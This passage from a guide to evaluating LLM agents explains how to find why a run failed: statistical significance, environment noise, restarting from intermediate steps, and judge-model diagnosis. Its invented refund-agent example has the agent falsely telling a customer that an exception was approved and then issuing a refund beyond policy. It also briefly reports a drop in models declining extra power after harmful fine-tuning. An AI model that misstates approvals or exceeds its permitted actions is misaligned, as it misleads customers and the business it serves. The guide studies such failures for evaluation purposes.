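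The capability averages help locate the problem, but it may not show up in them. With the within-case variance from the earlier example, the standard error of a change in a ten-case group is about 0.05, so a drop of 0.09 could be chance. The single case is much clearer evidence. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0001 for a change from ten passes out of ten to one, well below Holm's strictest limit of 0.001. A change from ten passes to six has a p-value of 0.09, which is not significant even without a correction. A case with a serious named failure may therefore need more than ten runs.

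Kaplan found the same pattern in an experiment on models trained with harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, but the share of acceptable answers about self-interest (whether the model declines extra resources or power) fell by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for that behaviour and measured a drop of 12 points. A smaller drop on retesting is normal, because the largest of several changes is often partly luck. The shop should likewise rerun its worst case before deciding how much damage the new prompt has done.

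For a release decision, the shop can replace the all-must-pass rule with three conditions. Each case where a failure would be serious, such as an improper refund, must meet its own required pass rate. The paired difference over the whole suite must rule out a drop larger than the shop can accept. No case may show a significant drop after Holm's correction, unless someone has read its transcripts and found that the test, not the agent, was at fault.

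## Finding the cause of a failed run

In the invented comparison, the new refund agent passed only one of the ten runs in which the customer threatened a bad review, while the old one passed all ten. The shop knows which case got worse, but not what to repair. The new prompt is the most obvious possible cause, but Huo and colleagues point out that a failure may also come from random sampling, the environment or a mixture of causes. A failed run can have five kinds of cause, and each needs a different response.

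### Five causes and how to separate them

| Cause | Evidence in the records | Experiment that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in the test | A person who reads the transcript would pass the run | Grade a reference run, then correct the check and grade the failed run again |
| The environment | Timeouts, killed processes, leftover data, or failures that cluster in one batch | Rerun from a clean state with ample resources, or replay recorded tool results |
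| Chance within an acceptable pass rate | Rare failures with nothing in common | Rerun the unchanged case from a clean state and compare the pass rate with the required one |
| The surrounding software | The model's input lacked a fact or contained a wrong one, or the software misread the model's output | Change one component and keep everything else |
| The model's own decision | The input was complete and correct, and the model still chose the wrong action | Send the model the same input many times, then try another model |

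This is the best order for checking the causes. Jarmak recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming the agent. Regrading a stored transcript also takes almost no time or compute, while rerunning a case with a broken check only repeats the wrong verdict. If the reference run fails, the test is defective. If it passes, someone still has to read the failed transcript, in case the check is too narrow.

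Chance is a plausible explanation only if the failures are about as frequent as the required pass rate allows. An agent with a pass rate of 0.95 has a 40% chance of failing at least one run in ten, so a single failure is no sign of a new defect. The chance of nine or more failures in ten runs is about 2 in 100 billion. A failure within the acceptable rate still has a cause, and calling it chance only means that the operator has already decided to tolerate failures at that rate.

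Replaying recorded tool results can show whether the tools caused a failure. Suppose the order look-up sometimes returns an empty record. The team saves the tool results from a successful run, and the test software returns them whenever the agent makes the same calls. If the failures stop, the live results probably caused them. If the agent makes a call that wasn't recorded, the software has nothing to return and should mark the run as unresolved. Jarmak also advises storing a replay as a new branch beside the original run, because overwriting the original would destroy the evidence.

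To test the surrounding software, the team changes one component at a time. Suppose the release with the new prompt also changed the program that shortens long conversations before they reach the model. The shop runs all four combinations 20 times:

| Prompt | Shortening program | Passes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20 |
| New | Old | 19 |
| Old | New | 3 |
| New | New | 2 |

The shortening program causes nearly all the failures, and the prompt has almost no effect. If each change had passed 19 or 20 runs on its own and only the combination had failed, the cause would have been an interaction between the two. Testing only one of the changes would have missed it.

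The next step is to read exactly what the model received. Here, the program had deleted the policy page by the time the customer complained a third time, so the model's input no longer included the 30-day limit. If the team puts the page back and the agent passes again, that confirms the cause.

If the page had been there all along, the model's decision would be the likely cause. The team can measure how often the model makes this mistake by sending it the recorded input from just before the refund, say 50 times. If the model calls the refund tool in 15 of those runs, it makes the wrong decision about 30% of the time in that situation. A clearer prompt may still be the best fix, even if the model's decision caused the failure.

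### What the failed assertions suggest

The pattern of failed assertions often shows where to start.

| What failed in the refund case | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Both refund gates, although the agent said all the right things | Whether the model wrote the refund call |
| Only the gate on the refunds table | Leftover data or another program, since the agent never called the tool |
| Only the gate on the refund tool | Whether the tool rejected the call or the agent cancelled the refund |
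| Only the forbidden promise | The model's raw output, then what its input said about the policy |
| Only the concept of the 30-day limit | The judge's verdict, then whether the model's input contained the limit |

If the agent said the right things but a refund exists, the team checks the model's raw output for the refund call. If the call is there, the team looks for what led the model to write it. If it isn't, the surrounding software made the call, for example by retrying an old request, and changing the prompt would not reliably fix the problem.

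If the agent promised a refund but none exists, the model may have made a false promise without trying to issue one. It may also have tried to issue the refund in a malformed call that the parser discarded. Both gates would then pass, but once the parser was repaired, the same call would issue an improper refund. The team therefore has to read the raw output as well as the list of executed calls.

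If all nine failed runs break the same assertion, they probably share a cause. If they break different ones, there may be several defects, or one general problem such as missing context.

### How much the environment can change a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each have a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic noticed that its scores differed from the official leaderboard's and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system stopped a task as soon as the task exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

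Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same agent software under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Two things changed at different points:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the strict limit to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times as much to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
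| Whole range | Fell by 5.3 points | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

The first row shows that a crash in the transcript doesn't prove that the environment caused the failure. Most of the agents that crashed under the strict limit also failed with more memory, because they weren't working toward a correct solution. To confirm the cause, the team has to raise the limit and rerun the case.

Giving the tasks more than three times the recommended resources made them easier. In one task, some models installed a large set of data-analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. The resource setting therefore partly determined which models did well. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which the system stops a task, with a gap wide enough to absorb brief peaks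 but narrow enough that scores at the two levels don't clearly differ.

The effect depends on the task. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, which need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic has also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this.

A support agent needs little memory, so slow tools are a more likely cause of failure than a memory shortage. If the order look-up times out because 50 tests are running at once, the team should run fewer tests in parallel. But if the look-up also times out for real customers on busy days, an agent that responds by issuing a refund has a defect, and removing the timeout from the test would hide that defect.

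### Restarting the agent from successive steps

Once the team has ruled out the test and the environment as causes, it can look for the step where the run went wrong. Reading the transcript often isn't enough, because the visible error may come long after the decision that led to it. A more direct method is to restart the agent many times from each point in the failed run and count how often it still succeeds.

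Suppose the refund agent usually passes a full conversation, but one run ended in an improper refund. The shop restarts it 20 times from the beginning and 20 times after each step:

| Restart after | What the agent had just done | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The start | Nothing yet | 85% |
| Step 1 | Looked up the order | 85% |
| Step 2 | Read the policy page | 80% |
| Step 3 | Refused the refund | 80% |
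| Step 4 | Offered to ask for an exception | 10% |
| Step 5 | Told the customer that the exception had been approved | 0% |
| Step 6 | Issued the refund | 0% |

The error appears in the database only at step 6, but the success rate collapses at step 4, so that is where to look. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(t) as the probability of success when the agent continues from step t. The loss at step t is

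drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the drops in success rate add up to the starting rate, so each step has a share of the total loss. Step 4 accounts for 0.70 of the 0.85 lost, or 82%.

Each restart has to reproduce the situation after step t exactly. For the refund agent, that means restoring the recorded messages, the clock and the database as they were at that moment. Shen and colleagues studied coding agents, so they repeated the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared every result and every changed file with the record. They discarded a run at the first mismatch. They could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, mainly because the others printed values that change every time.

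Testing every step of a long transcript takes many runs. Shen and colleagues began with eight continuations at every fifth step up to step 50, and at every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 points between two tested steps, they tested the midpoint and kept halving the interval. They then increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. The method took 331 continuations per transcript on average, including about 55 used only to check the answers of judge models.

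They applied the method to 47 failed runs of an agent on SWE-bench Verified. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss in success rate. In the other 30, the success rate fell gradually over several steps. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first code edit. In one example, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to none. A reader would probably have overlooked that search, because searching for a file is not an error in itself.

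The method has three limits. First, it only works well on cases the agent sometimes passes, because a success rate that starts near zero can't fall much. For the case that now passes one run in ten, changing one component is more informative. Second, the method may not find the exact step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure repeatedly on the measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Third, a continuation has only the steps left in the original budget, so some late drops happen because the agent was running out of steps rather than because it had made a mistake.

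*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) distinguishes continuing a run from a clean restart, which returns everything to its original state, and a context reset, which clears the conversation but keeps the agent's changes to the environment. Comparing the results of a restart and a reset can help with diagnosis. If the agent succeeds after a context reset, something in the conversation was misleading it. If it succeeds only after a clean restart, its earlier changes to the environment are probably the problem.

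### When several steps could each be the cause

The agent could have prevented the improper refund by correcting itself at any one of steps 4, 5 or 6, so "the cause" needs a definition, and researchers use different ones. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest if several qualify. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

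| Definition | Step in the refund example |
|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success | 4 |
| First failure without recovery | 4 if the agent merely didn't recover, 5 if recovery must have been impossible |
| Failure that best explains the outcome | Possibly 6, since that step paid out the money |
| Largest drop in the success rate | 4 |

The second row has two answers because 10% of continuations still succeeded after step 4.

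The first definition assumes that every step after the correction is also correct, so an early mistake can qualify even if the agent recovered from it. In one example that Barke and colleagues found in Zhang and colleagues' data, the label marked a failed attempt to open a file with a web browser. The system recovered by switching to a file reader and failed only later, when it invented a file path.

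Restarts also can't reveal a defect that is present throughout the run. Suppose the policy page doesn't mention exceptions, and the refund tool accepts orders of any age. Both contributed to the improper refund, but they are the same in every continuation, so they cause no drop at any step. Restricting the tool might still be the best repair.

Jarmak suggests recording the whole chain, including which component introduced the error, which ones passed it on and which one was supposed to stop it. A component that could have caught the error is at fault only if it was supposed to catch it. If the evidence fits two explanations equally well, she recommends marking the cause "unresolved" and noting which missing observation would have decided between them. For example, if the log omits the model's exact input, you can't tell from it whether the model failed to apply the 30-day limit or never received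 it.

### Categories of failure

A list of failure categories, or taxonomy, lets a team count causes across many runs. Barke and colleagues read transcripts and grouped their notes into nine categories, including ignoring instructions, inventing information, misreading a tool's output, and system failure. Bi and colleagues use ten categories, divided into failures of reasoning, control flow (such as repeating steps or stopping too early), and action.

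*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns each failure to the model, the software around it, the environment or the grader. These correspond to four of the five causes in the table above and show who has to make the repair. The fifth, chance, is missing because you can't tell from a single failed run how often the failure occurs.

The common categories of failure differ between systems. In Barke and colleagues' data, incomplete information from the user explained 33% of the failures in simulated shop conversations but none in general web and file tasks. Safety blocks and access restrictions explained 20.5% of the web and file failures but none in the shop conversations. A team can get ideas from a published list of categories, but it can only learn which ones matter by reading its own transcripts.

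### How well automated diagnosis works

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive step. They usually start with Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

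Later methods give the judge more structure. Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, derives rules from the tool descriptions, the policy and the transcript so far, and checks each step against them. For instance, if an agent says a shop has 11 T-shirt options, a rule checks that number by counting the options in the tool's output. A judge then uses the list of violations to choose the critical step. The dataset has 170 failed runs.

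AgentScope, a system by Bi and colleagues, turns the transcript into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then looks for each type of failure separately. To get runs with a known cause of failure, they inserted 303 failures into successful runs.

| Failed runs | Exact step, simple judge | Exact step, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues, 39 shop conversations | 30% | 43% |
| Barke and colleagues, 42 cloud incidents | 80% | 83% |
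| Barke and colleagues, 44 web and file tasks | 33% | 36% |
| Barke and colleagues, 45 runs from other datasets | 52% | 62% |
| Bi and colleagues, 303 inserted failures | 1–18% | 28–35% |

The high figures for cloud incidents are less impressive than they look, because those runs had a median of only three steps. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but the gain over their own simple judge was 2 to 13 percentage points. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost about 18 cents per transcript, compared with 5 cents for the simple judge.

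AgentScope's gains on inserted failures are large, but natural failures may be harder to isolate. It named the right category for 42% to 46% of inserted failures, compared with 18% to 21% for a simple judge, though a diagnosis counted as correct if any of the categories it proposed was right. On the hand-built systems in Who&When, AgentScope found the exact step in 22% to 26% of runs. With GPT-5.1, that was no better overall than asking the model about one step at a time.

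A common mistake is to blame a late symptom rather than the error that led to it. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the file. AgentRx instead identified a safety block at step 51 as the cause. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this "downstream contamination". Their method scores how unusual each step looks and passes part of that score back to the earlier steps it depended on. With a small model, it found the exact step in 48% of the automatically generated Who&When runs and 34% of the hand-built ones. Across the five sets of runs tested, accuracy ranged from 23% to 62%.

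A judge reading a long transcript may settle on a plausible cause before it has read all the evidence. In September 2026, Raj and colleagues proposed Continual Search, a method that follows the judge's first diagnosis with three prompts to challenge it and look for unread evidence. In a test on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for naming the type of failure from 0.471 to 0.608. When the model was prompted only to reconsider, its score was 0.479.

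The gain may not hold for other judges. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt, so telling it to search made no difference. On short transcripts, where the judge had already read nearly everything, more questioning tended to make it abandon correct answers, and GPT-5.5's score on Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437. A team should therefore use the method for long logs and accept the judge's first answer for short ones, such as a ten-turn refund conversation.

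Continual Search also helped find defects in the tests. On its first attempt, Opus 4.8 found 5% of the known defects in the 50 runs. After one extra prompt, it found half of them, with no false alarms. The audit method of Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found 83%, but only about half of its reports were correct. The audit is therefore better for listing possible defects, and Continual Search for deciding which to investigate first.

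### How far to trust human labels

All these accuracy figures depend on uncertain labels. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Barke and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. But they shared a fixed list of categories and a checklist for doubtful cases, so their high agreement shows that they applied the same rules but doesn't show that they found the true cause.

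Shen and colleagues used restarts to test labels that four judge models had given to the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. The judges marked 95 different steps in total, and the agent's success rate did not fall at 64 of them. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Two of the judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The tests may have missed some real drops, because a comparison could use only 16 continuations on each side. Even so, only 4 of the 95 steps had a measured drop of 20 points or more, so few of the labels can mark the point where the run was lost.

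In Shen and colleagues' simulations, having a judge propose a step and using restarts to confirm it reduced the number of continuations only from 276 to 255, because the proposed step was rarely the right one. Judges are more useful for sorting many failures into rough groups and finding relevant passages in long logs. Before making an expensive repair, the team should confirm the cause with an experiment.

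### Turning the diagnosis into a new case

A confirmed diagnosis tells the team what to add to its tests, and only some causes call for a new case:

- **A defect in the test:** the team corrects the check and adds the wrongly rejected run to its hand-written examples, with the verdict "pass".
- **The environment:** the team adds a check before each run, for example that the order look-up responds, so that an outage makes a run unresolved instead of failed.
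- **Chance within an acceptable rate:** the team records the failure but needs no new case.
- **The surrounding software:** the team tests the faulty component directly, often without a model. For the shortening program, code can supply a long conversation and check that the policy page is still there afterwards. One run is enough if the program always gives the same result.
- **The model's own decision:** the team writes a new case that starts just before the decision.

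In the exception example, the new case begins after step 3, when the agent has looked up the order, read the policy and refused the refund. The next input is the customer's complaint. The named failure is "offers to ask for an exception when the customer insists on a refund for a 45-day-old order", and a judge checks for that offer. The shop first has to decide whether the offer is wrong. If managers sometimes make exceptions, the named failure should instead be the agent's false statement at step 5 that someone had approved one.

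The saved run supplies the starting state. Jarmak recommends keeping the run's decisions, tool results and state changes along with the prompt and expected answer, so that a later test can check which of them must stay the same.

The team then runs the new case on both the faulty and the repaired agent. The failure is uncommon even when runs start just before the decision, since about 80% of continuations from step 3 succeeded before the repair. If the faulty agent passes 16 of 20 runs and the repaired one passes all 20, a gain that large would occur about 5% of the time if the repair had no effect. If the faulty agent passes 32 of 40 runs and the repaired one passes all 40, that probability falls to 0.3%. The team also keeps the original refund case in the suite, because the agent may stop offering exceptions but still give in to the customer in another way.
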